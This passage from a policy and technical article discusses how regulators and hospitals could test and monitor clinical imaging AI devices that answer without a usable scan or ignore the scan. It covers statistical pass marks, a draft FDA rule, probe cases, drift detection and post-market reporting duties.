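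The bigger legal problem is that a device rule would not reach all clinical AI, because the FDA's authority, as ACR notes, covers only a subset of it. Software that analyses medical images is mostly covered, because Congress kept image analysis in the definition of a device when it excluded some decision-support software in 2016. ACR also expects tools that draft reports from images to count as radiology devices. General-purpose chatbots are mostly not covered, so the rule would not protect the patient whose mole photograph failed to upload.

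Models that hospitals build for themselves are another uncertainty. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. In a similar dispute, a district court struck down the FDA's rule on tests that laboratories design for their own use, and the agency did not appeal, as Medtech Insight's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development* reports. That case concerned laboratory services, so it does not settle how a court would treat software.

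### How many trials a pass requires

Suppose a device wrongly answers a share $p$ of requests that arrive without an image. The chance that it makes no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the device makes no errors in 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%, so the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about ten times as many trials. The table also shows how many trials are needed if the rule allows one or two errors.

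| Errors allowed | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

Allowing one error makes the test longer but fairer. A device with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing a 300-trial test that allows no errors. If the test allows one error in 473 trials, the chance falls to about 8%.

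Repeated attempts weaken either version. A device that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the manufacturer could run the test 14 times with new requests and report only the best result, the chance of reporting an error-free run would be about 50%. The rule should therefore require the manufacturer to register the test in advance and report every run.

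The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Sending the same question with the same black image 300 times to a device with its randomness switched off gives only one observation. The requests have to differ in their questions, patient histories and output formats, roughly as they would in use. An image-only device has no text to vary and always produces the same result for a given blank file, so the tester should cover many types of invalid file.

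Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often images go missing. Suppose a hospital network sends 100,000 requests a year and loses the image in one of every 1,000. At a failure rate of 1%, the device would produce about one invented answer a year, compared with about one a decade at 0.1%.

### A paired test for swaps

A swap test needs a different calculation because the device is supposed to answer. The example below uses invented results for 200 questions that the device originally got right. Each question is repeated with two other films, one for which the correct answer is the same and one for which it is the opposite.

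| | Answer changed with the same-answer film | Answer kept with the same-answer film |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer changed with the opposite-answer film** | 15 | 135 |
| **Answer kept with the opposite-answer film** | 5 | 45 |

If the device ignored the finding, its answer would be equally likely to change with either film. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks this by setting aside the 15 questions where both answers changed and the 45 where neither did. The other 140, where only one answer changed, should split about evenly if the device ignored the finding. They split 135 to 5, which is far too uneven to be chance.

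The same counts give the swap score. If $u$ is the number of questions where only the opposite-answer film changed the answer, and $w$ the number where only the same-answer film did, then for $n$ questions

$$S=\frac{u-w}{n}=\frac{135-5}{200}=0.65.$$

Requiring only a statistically significant result would set the bar too low. With enough questions, a device with a swap score of 0.05 would pass, although it barely responds to the finding. The rule should instead use a lower confidence limit for $S$. The standard error is

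$$\sqrt{\frac{(u+w)/n-S^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.70-0.4225}{200}}\approx 0.037,$$

so the 95% lower limit is $0.65-1.645\times 0.037$, or about 0.59. With results like these, about 300 questions would bring the limit to within 0.05 of the score. The manufacturer would need that many for each important finding, since an average can hide a disease that the device hardly detects.

### A model rule

The draft rule below distinguishes image-only devices, devices that take an image and text and choose from fixed answers, and generative devices that write free text. All limits apply with 95% confidence. The numbers are starting points, because nobody has established which failure rates clinicians and patients would accept.

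| | Image-only | Image plus text, fixed answers | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invalid inputs** | Blank and unrelated images | No image, blank and unrelated images | The same, plus a missing earlier scan if the device compares scans |
| **Pass mark** | Rejects every type of blank; answers under 1% of unrelated images | Answers under 1% in each condition | Describes a missing scan in under 1% of cases, or 0.1% if nobody qualified checks the image |
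| **Use of a valid image** | Region masking and matched comparison films; results reported and explained | Both swaps; lower limit for $S$ no more than 0.10 below the score implied by the claimed accuracy | The same, applied to the main findings in the text |
| **Degraded images** | Confident errors no more common than on clean images | The same | The same |
| **False abstention** | Under 5% of readable scans | Under 5% | Under 5% |
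| **Public report** | Results by condition, scanner and treatment status | Results by condition and finding, including accuracy without the image | The same, plus how often human graders agreed with any automatic judge |

The manufacturer would test the finished product, including its prompt, file checks and output format. A device could therefore pass the blank-image condition even if its underlying model would answer when given a blank image. The device would have to pass each condition separately, because good results on blank images could otherwise offset poor results on unrelated ones.

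Image-only devices have no swap condition because it would add little. The image is their only input, so a swap would just produce their ordinary output for the replacement film. The main risk is shortcuts within the image, which the rule addresses with masking and with comparison films matched for scanner, ward and treatment. It sets no pass mark for either. If a device keeps a high AUC with the lungs hidden, the manufacturer has to explain why, and the reviewer decides whether real evidence outside the lungs is a credible explanation.

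For devices that also take text, the swap standard comes from the manufacturer's claims. If the manufacturer claims 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the swap score should be about 0.80 (0.90 + 0.90 − 1). The score's lower limit would have to be at least 0.70, so the device in the worked example would fail with 0.59. If the claims were 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the lower limit would need to be only 0.55, and the device would pass. Manufacturers could lower their claims to pass, but the FDA and buyers would see the lower figures. The patient's text stays the same in both swaps, and a device that reports a conflict between the text and the new image should get credit for it.

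This standard applies only to answers about what the image shows. A device that estimates the overall probability of disease may be right to give some weight to the history after a swap, and its manufacturer would have to justify a different standard.

A generative device fails a missing-scan trial if its text describes the scan at all, even as normal. The stricter limit of 0.1% applies when no qualified person looks at the original image before somebody acts on the text. Testing against this limit would take nearly 3,000 different requests, which is longer but still feasible. The Chamber objects to treating every patient-facing function as high risk and wants the FDA to consider who reviews the output. The stricter limit roughly does this.

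For degraded images, the manufacturer would test its product with the faults most likely to affect it, at severity levels that radiologists had graded. In the earlier severity example, device A would meet the condition, because its confident errors fell as the images got worse, and device B would not. For images that radiologists couldn't read, the limit on answers without a warning would be 10%. Device A gave 50 such answers in 1,000 and would pass.

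The abstention limit stops manufacturers from meeting the other conditions by refusing difficult scans. To show a rate below 5%, a device could decline at most 16 of 500 scans that radiologists considered readable. The 500 should include mildly degraded images, on which device A gave many unnecessary warnings. The rule would count a warning that sends the scan back for a full reading as an abstention, so device A, which did well on confident errors, would fail unless its manufacturer made the warnings more selective.

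The public report would list the number of right, wrong and abstained answers in each condition, the share of "yes" answers in the test set, and the software version. The summaries that Salih and colleagues examined often lacked such detail. Buyers could use the counts to recalculate the results and compare products.

### Rule, guidance, standard, label or contract

A regulator could put these requirements into several kinds of document, and hospitals could adopt some of them without a regulator.

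| Option | Who has to comply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding special control | Every manufacturer of that type of device | The FDA can refuse a device that lacks the test | Slow to change |
| Guidance | Nobody, though most manufacturers pay attention | Can explain methods in detail | Manufacturers can choose another approach |
| Recognised standard | Manufacturers that choose to declare conformity | One method for many countries, which experts can revise | Can take years to write |
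| Labelling duty | Every manufacturer, but with no pass mark | Informs buyers at low cost | A poor device can stay on sale |
| Purchasing terms | Suppliers to that hospital | Can start now and cover software that is not a device | Small hospitals have little bargaining power |

Guidance is the easiest place for the FDA to start. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance already has sections on performance validation and on the public summary of a submission, so the FDA could add a missing-image test to the final version. But manufacturers would not have to follow the guidance.

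The precedents from ECG monitors and pulse oximeters support using a recognised standard. A standard could specify file types, noise levels and methods of matching films, and the committee that writes it could revise these without changing the law. Innolitics similarly argues for shared benchmarks, which would give FDA reviewers scores they could compare across products. Manufacturers' experts usually help write such standards, which helps keep the tests practical but could also lead to lenient pass marks, so hospitals and independent researchers need a place on the committee.

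A standard alone is voluntary. The most workable approach is probably to pair it with a short special control that requires manufacturers to test missing, wrong and degraded inputs and publish the results. The standard would describe the test method. If the standard is late, the special control can take effect without it, and reviewers can assess each manufacturer's method in the meantime.

The FDA may soon have a good opportunity to write such a control. If the first software that drafts reports from scans takes the De Novo route, the agency could include a missing-scan test in the special controls for all later devices of that type. Covington notes that FDA policy on planned AI updates also developed through precedent, and that the first plans appeared in about 2020, years before the formal guidance.

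Adding the control to existing types of radiology software would probably take longer. The American College of Radiology pointed out that granting Harrison.ai's petition would have amended the regulations by order, without the usual notice-and-comment rulemaking. But that order would have removed a requirement, and manufacturers would be more likely to contest an order that added a test.

Without waiting for a rule, a hospital could sign a contract that requires the supplier to provide its test results for missing, swapped and degraded images, and lets the hospital repeat a sample of the tests before it pays. A large hospital group or national health service could insist on these terms, and smaller hospitals would benefit if it also required the supplier to publish the results.

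## Monitoring that would catch a device that ignores its input

A device that passes every test before sale can still fail later if a hospital changes its routing or a supplier replaces the underlying model. Post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of evidence about a device after it is on sale, should check for two faults. The device may answer even though the scan never arrived, or it may receive the scan intact but answer from the patient's history or a shortcut instead. Most surveillance begins when somebody notices a wrong answer, so it can miss both faults, because the answers they produce look normal and are often right.

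### Adverse-event reports

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance. An instrument that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose meter with a phone app for 275, and neither device reads scans. Only two reports came under QAS, the FDA product code for software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans.

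The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. Its table doesn't seem to support this, because the four largest product codes add up to 776 reports, or 82%. Reports are highly concentrated either way. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 events for 36 of 691 devices, so about 95% had none. In older data from 2015 to 2019, *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports about stand-alone software among 5.1 million for all devices.

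These low numbers could mean that the software is safe, but we would also expect them if nobody recognised its errors as malfunctions. A radiologist who finds no fluid on a film that the AI called positive will probably write the correct report and move on. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have the disease. A device that gave every patient the same score would also be ignoring its input. No single result is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. The fault is visible only across the whole group, but the reporting system collects individual cases.

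A doctor who reports a wrong answer may not know which file the device received. Many reports lack even simpler details. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional.

Some input faults reach the database. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events in which problems arose at every stage, including acquiring the data the AI needs. Faults that stop a device or give an absurd result are presumably overrepresented, because people notice them.

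### Recalls

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised by August 2024. They searched for FDA event reports and for field safety notices, which manufacturers send to users in Europe about corrective actions. They found neither for 826 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those recalled had no event report or safety notice. Anyone monitoring only these two sources would therefore have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

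*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* counted 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices. The two studies probably matched recalls to devices differently. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and 43.4% of all recall events came within a year of clearance. Manufacturers therefore find and correct wrong outputs, often quickly, but these categories don't distinguish a device that misread a scan from one that never used it.

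Recalls of other imaging products show how a wrong or damaged scan can reach a user, or an AI model further along the chain:

- **The wrong patient.** When a user selected a patient in GE HealthCare's AW Server and opened a viewing application, it could show the previous patient's examination. The FDA's record notes that the system gave no warning.
- **The wrong side.** EchoPixel's software could display images with left and right, or top and bottom, the wrong way round, according to the FDA.
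- **Progressive rotation.** Some GE CT systems could rotate each successive image a little further, up to about 56 degrees by the end of the examination, as *FDA recall Z-0603-2025* describes. The anatomy turned as a whole, without distortion.
- **Images that cover different areas.** MIM Software's product could overstate the uptake of a radioactive tracer when it combined two images with different fields of view. The FDA attributes this fault, like those in AW Server and EchoPixel's software, to software design.

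A user can demonstrate any of these faults with one examination, for instance by comparing the name on the worklist with the name on the image. None of the records concerns a model that ignored its scan. To demonstrate that fault, someone has to change the scan and see whether the model's answer changes, which nobody has a reason to do in ordinary clinical work.

### Drift detection

Drift detection compares recent data with data from a reference period. Software can track properties of the inputs, such as brightness, or of the outputs, such as the share of films that the device classifies as positive.

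Input monitoring is good at catching large failures. If a router fault turned every film black, the average brightness would fall within minutes. Output monitoring might catch it too, if the device reports more disease when it gets no image.

Occasional losses are much harder to see. Suppose a device reports fluid on 20% of normal requests and on 60% of requests that have lost their image. If one request in 1,000 loses its image, the overall share becomes

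$$0.999\times 0.20+0.001\times 0.60=0.2004.$$

The change is 0.04 percentage points. A hospital would need about four million requests to distinguish it from chance, even if it knew the normal rate exactly.

A device that has ignored its scans since it was installed shows no drift, because the reference period contains the same fault. A better sign of the fault is output that stays flat when it should change. If radiologists' reports of pneumonia rise from 8% to 14% of films in winter and the device keeps flagging 10%, something is wrong. But the rate could still rise in winter if the device answers from the referral text, because more referrals would mention cough and fever.

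### Agreement with radiologists' reports

A hospital can also compare the device's answers with the radiologists' final reports. This is an accuracy study on current patients, so it has the weakness of accuracy studies. It can even be less informative, because a radiologist who sees the AI result beside the scan may be influenced by it. If the software drafts the report, high agreement may just mean that radiologists leave most of the draft unchanged.

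Agreement is more useful when the hospital measures it separately for patients whose history and scan conflict. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients whose notes all record fluid around the lung. In 200 of them, the fluid has since drained.

| | Agrees when fluid remains (of 800) | Agrees when fluid has drained (of 200) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that reads the film | 720 | 180 | 90% |
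| Device that follows the notes | 800 | 0 | 80% |

The overall figures are ten points apart, and adding patients with simpler histories could narrow the gap further. But the gap is 90 points for patients whose fluid has drained. These cases work like the swap tests described earlier, except that the hospital doesn't have to alter anything. It does need radiologists to report on at least a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer.

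The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices includes a similar idea, in which independent clinicians would review a sample of real inputs and outputs, according to Innolitics. The reviewers should open the file that the device received, not the copy in the hospital's archive. Otherwise they may compare an invented description with an intact scan and conclude that the device misread it. The sample would also contain few lost images. A hospital that reviewed 200 requests a month and lost one image in 1,000 would find one about every five months.

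### Shared registries

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects AI results and matching information from radiology reports at participating sites. A registry has far more cases than a single hospital, so it can measure performance in small groups such as untreated patients with collapsed lungs. It can also compare sites. If a device agrees with reports 90% of the time at 30 hospitals but 75% at another, the outlying hospital has good reason to check its routing.

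If the device ignores the scan at every site, the sites will have similar results and none will stand out. A registry could also run active tests by sending the same altered images to every site and collecting the results. This would separate faults in the device from faults in one hospital's network.

### Probe cases

A probe case is a test input with a known correct response, sent through a deployed system to check that it still works as required. Clinical laboratories do something similar when they run control samples of known concentration through their analysers. A hospital could use three kinds of probe case.

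| Probe | Correct response | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| A request with a blank or missing image | Report that there is no usable scan | The device answers when a scan is lost |
| The same text with two films that have opposite answers | Follow the film | The device may be ignoring valid scans |
| A film that the device has already read correctly | Give the same result as before | The software or the route to it may have changed |

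When two films have opposite correct answers, a device that ignores the film gives both the same answer and so gets one wrong. Ten such pairs would be enough to expose it, because a device with 90% sensitivity and specificity would make an error on about 19% of pairs and is extremely unlikely to fail all ten.

Blank probes need larger numbers, because the failure may be occasional. If a device answers 2% of blank probes, the chance that it fails at least once in 150 is

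$$1-0.98^{150}\approx 0.95.$$

This is the calculation used for tests before sale, but after sale the number of probes also determines how long the fault goes unnoticed.

| Share of blank probes answered | Probes for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Time at five probes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 days |
| 2% | 149 | 30 days |
| 1% | 299 | 60 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 20 months |

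A single hospital sending five probes a day can detect a 2% failure rate reasonably quickly, but not a rate of 0.1%. Twenty hospitals that pooled their results could detect the lower rate in about a month.

A hospital should not withdraw a device after one failure, because even a device with an acceptable failure rate of 0.1% has a 14% chance of failing at least once in 150 probes. If the hospital acts only after two failures, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1%, but the chance of catching a device with a 2% failure rate also falls, from 95% to about 80%. A sensible compromise is to send several hundred more probes after the first failure.

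The blank probes should vary, as in a test before sale, but repeated films are also useful. If the device's randomness is switched off and a repeated film gets a new result, the software has probably changed.

A probe sent directly to the model tests only the model, while one that enters at the router, as though it came from the X-ray machine, also tests the examination codes, the gateway and any file check along the way.

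### Keeping probes out of patient records

A probe that enters at the router could end up in a patient's record or put a fictional case of collapsed lung at the top of the radiologists' worklist. The gateway at Mayo Clinic Florida, which removes and later restores patients' identities, may offer a way to prevent this.

A hospital could reserve a block of patient and examination numbers for probes. The gateway would strip these numbers like any others, so the model couldn't distinguish a probe from a real request. When the result came back with its reserved number, the router would send it to a test log instead of the viewer. The archive, the worklist and the billing system should each also refuse the reserved numbers, in case somebody changes the routing rule.

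The hospital should also check every day that the log contains one result for each probe. A missing result needs investigation because it might have gone to the wrong place, or the device might have failed without producing any output.

Swap probes carry an additional risk because they contain real films. Staff should never put a replacement film into a current patient's request. They should copy the request's text, remove identifying details, and give the whole probe a reserved number. The films should come from the hospital's own collection, with whatever permission its privacy rules require, because the model's training data may include public films. The contract should also bar the supplier from using the probes for training.

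### Running a copy without the image

Probes use invented requests, but a hospital can also test the device on real ones. It can send the device a second copy of a request with the image removed and store the answer where clinicians can't see it. Asadi and colleagues point out that if a system's answers barely change without the image, it is not basing them on the image.

This test needs no labels and uses the questions the hospital already asks. If the device declines to answer the copy with the image removed, it has passed a removal test. If it answers, the hospital can record how often such answers match those given with the image.

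A match can occur even when the device used the image, because a good guess often agrees with a good reading. A change in the match rate over time is easier to interpret. Suppose 70% of answers matched when the hospital installed the device and 92% match after an update. With 300 copies a month, chance would rarely change the rate by more than about five points, so the hospital should follow up with opposite-answer films.

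This method doesn't work for devices that always decline when there is no image, because they produce no second answer to compare. These devices may still ignore valid scans, so the hidden copy needs another patient's film instead. The method also doesn't suit image-only devices, which have no text to answer from.

### Checks before the model runs

Software can check each input for faults before the model receives it:

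- Compare a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) at the scanner and at the model, to detect damage in transit.
- Count the slices and measure the gaps between them.
- Measure how much the pixel values vary, to detect a blank.
- Match the patient and examination numbers in the file with those in the request.
- Use a small image model to confirm the body part and its orientation.

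The last check matters because a header can be correct when the image is wrong. In GE's CT recall, the anatomy rotated without distortion, so counting slices or measuring pixel variation would not have detected the fault.

These checks take little effort and prevent many errors that other methods discover only afterwards. The hospital can also use a log of rejected files to see how often it loses images, which it needs to know to decide how many probes to send. But no input check can detect a device that ignores a valid scan, because nothing is wrong with the input.

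### Run-time detectors

A run-time detector decides, for each request, whether to release the answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (June 2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. The detector compares the question with small patches of the image at successive layers of CLIP. The match tends to strengthen in the later layers when the image suits the question, but usually not when the image is blank or unrelated.

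Three quarters of the test images were invalid, and the paper calculates its mirage rate as a share of all requests. The 14 models' rates without the detector, given earlier as 57.3% to 75.0%, therefore mean they answered 76% to 100% of the invalid images. The detector alone reduced the rate to 7.5%. A larger version, which adds a check for blanks and the model's own assessment of the image, reduced it to between 5.9% and 7.2%, which is still 8% to 10% of the invalid images.

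The detector could refuse many valid images. The version with the best combined result classified 88.4% of requests correctly and let through invalid images in 6.4%. If the remaining 5.2% were all refusals of valid images, the detector refused 21% of the valid images. The true figure is probably lower, since some of those mistakes may have been harmless confusion between blank and unrelated images. But at 21%, a hospital with 10,000 requests, ten of them with invalid images, would catch about nine of the ten and refuse about 2,100 valid scans.

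The detector also can't reliably catch a mix-up between two patients, because a question like "Is there fluid around the lung?" suits anyone's chest X-ray. Matching the patient numbers is a better defence if the numbers are correct.

*Mirage Probes* (June 2026) tries to detect the harder fault, in which the model has the image but may not be using it. The researchers reran the model without the image. They labelled the original answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it responded that it couldn't answer. They then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict the label from the model's internal activity while the image was present.

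The table shows accuracy for two open models on two medical benchmarks, where guessing would get 50%. One classifier reads a single answer, and the other compares two answers to reworded versions of the same question, one from each group.

| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% |
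| Qwen3-32B-VL, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 76.2% |

For now, the method is a promising research tool but not a way to monitor devices in use. Its results for matched pairs are impressive, but a hospital normally has one answer and doesn't know which group it belongs to. The single-answer results are closer to what a hospital could expect, and they are too low for deciding which answers to release. The labels are also imperfect, because a model that reads an easy film correctly may give the same answer it would have guessed. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of closed models generally don't provide.

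Asadi and colleagues describe a third approach, from a companion study of heart images. A controlling program sends each of several vision-language models the original question, reworded and altered versions of it, and the question without its image. It then looks for answers that stay the same when they should change. The individual models still produced mirages, but the combined system's mirage rate fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

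This is the most encouraging result of the three, because the method tests whether each answer depends on the image and works without access to the model's internals. It effectively runs the hidden copy for every request, which multiplies the computation required. The figure of zero also needs some caution, because no mirages in 100 trials, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. A hospital that bought such a system should still send it probes.

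### When a supplier changes the model

Many generative devices will run on a foundation model that another company operates. If that company updates the model, the device changes even if its manufacturer does nothing. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, since Asadi and colleagues found that the latest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate than older ones.

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to these updates and, according to Covington, mentions contracts and technical controls. A contract can require notice before an update and let the manufacturer stay on a fixed version. The FDA also proposes voluntary files in which model developers would give it confidential information, including their commitments to announce updates. Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such details.

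A manufacturer can't rely on notice from its supplier alone. Innolitics proposed to the FDA in October 2024 that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night, to catch a cloud supplier that changes a model without warning. This is a good idea if the test includes missing and swapped images. A nightly test of accuracy alone could miss an update that made the model rely more on the text, because accuracy might stay the same or even improve. If an update made the model fail 2% of blank probes, a manufacturer running 150 varied blank probes a night would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure by the next morning.

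Fixed probes can reveal smaller changes, but a hosted model's outputs may vary slightly from run to run even without an update. The manufacturer should measure that normal variation first and investigate only changes that exceed it.

Locking the model version delays the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old models. The manufacturer then has to move to a new model and test the whole device again. A predetermined change control plan could specify those tests. It should require the updated device to match the old one on tests with missing images and opposite-answer films, as well as on accuracy.

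### Existing duties

The main surveillance laws are broad enough to cover probe cases, but none of them mentions any.

| Jurisdiction | Duty after sale | How it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| US | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Covers a dangerous failure once the manufacturer knows about it |
| US | Carry out a surveillance study if the FDA orders one under section 522 | The order could specify probes |
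| EU | Collect performance data actively, and report serious incidents and rising trends (MDR) | A manufacturer could put probes in its surveillance plan |
| EU | Monitor high-risk AI throughout its life (AI Act, from August 2028 for most AI devices) | The same, and hospitals also have duties |
| Great Britain | Keep a surveillance plan, and report serious incidents and trends (strengthened rules since June 2025) | A manufacturer could put probes in its plan |
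| China | Monitor and report adverse events, and evaluate risks periodically | Probe results could support the evaluation |

An FDA order under section 522 is the most direct of these tools because it can require a manufacturer to answer a specific question about its device. The FDA can issue one for a Class II or III device if, among other grounds, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Software that misses a collapsed lung could qualify. But each order covers only one device or type of device, and the FDA needs a reason before it can issue one.

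The EU's trend reporting comes closer to addressing faults that are visible only across a group of cases. Manufacturers must report a significant rise in incidents even when each one is minor. But they can count only the incidents that somebody notices, so a device that ignores its scans may produce no trend.

The AI Act also requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to their instructions and to tell the provider about risks. Where hospitals control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant to the system's purpose. A hospital that forwards blank files would struggle to meet this duty. If the manufacturer's instructions included a probe schedule, the duty to monitor would arguably cover it.

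### The FDA's proposed trade

The discussion paper lists three kinds of monitoring for generative devices: repeating the premarket benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples, and watching for drift. It also asks whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring. Crowell & Moring reports that the FDA had already asked for comments in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including what should trigger a reassessment.

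Whether monitoring can safely replace some of the evidence required before sale depends on which monitoring the FDA accepts. If a manufacturer offered only drift detection and clinician review, a device that ignored its scans could enter the market on weaker evidence and stay there. Repeating the benchmark would help only if it included missing and swapped images. The FDA could reasonably let monitoring replace evidence before sale only for failures that the monitoring has been shown to detect. The manufacturer could show this by removing images from a test installation and measuring how long its monitoring takes to raise an alarm.

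The paper also raises the question of whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. An AI supervisor that read only the device's reports would have no advantage over a person reading them, because a mirage looks like a normal description. The supervisor would need to see the image the device received, or be able to send the device requests without an image.

Besides the open question of the FDA's legal authority, Lenz identifies a gap in the agency's quality rules. The rules require new verification after release when a device's design changes, but a generative device's performance can drift without any design change by its manufacturer.

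### Who should run the probes

The manufacturer knows how the device should respond to a probe and can change the device, but only the hospital can test the whole route, because it controls the scanner, the router and the archive. It is probably most practical for the manufacturer to supply the probes, the software that sends them and the pass marks, and for the hospital to approve the reserved numbers and let the probes enter at the router. Small hospitals would then have little extra work.

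The manufacturer shouldn't be the only one evaluating its device. A registry or another independent body could supply some secret probes and publish the results for each software version.

A failed probe may also require the manufacturer to file a report. Under US rules, a malfunction can be reportable before it has harmed anyone if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A device that writes a normal chest report for a blank image could well meet that standard. The hospital would have the dated request, the exact file and the device's output, which is much better evidence than most of the 943 reports in the FDA's database contain.
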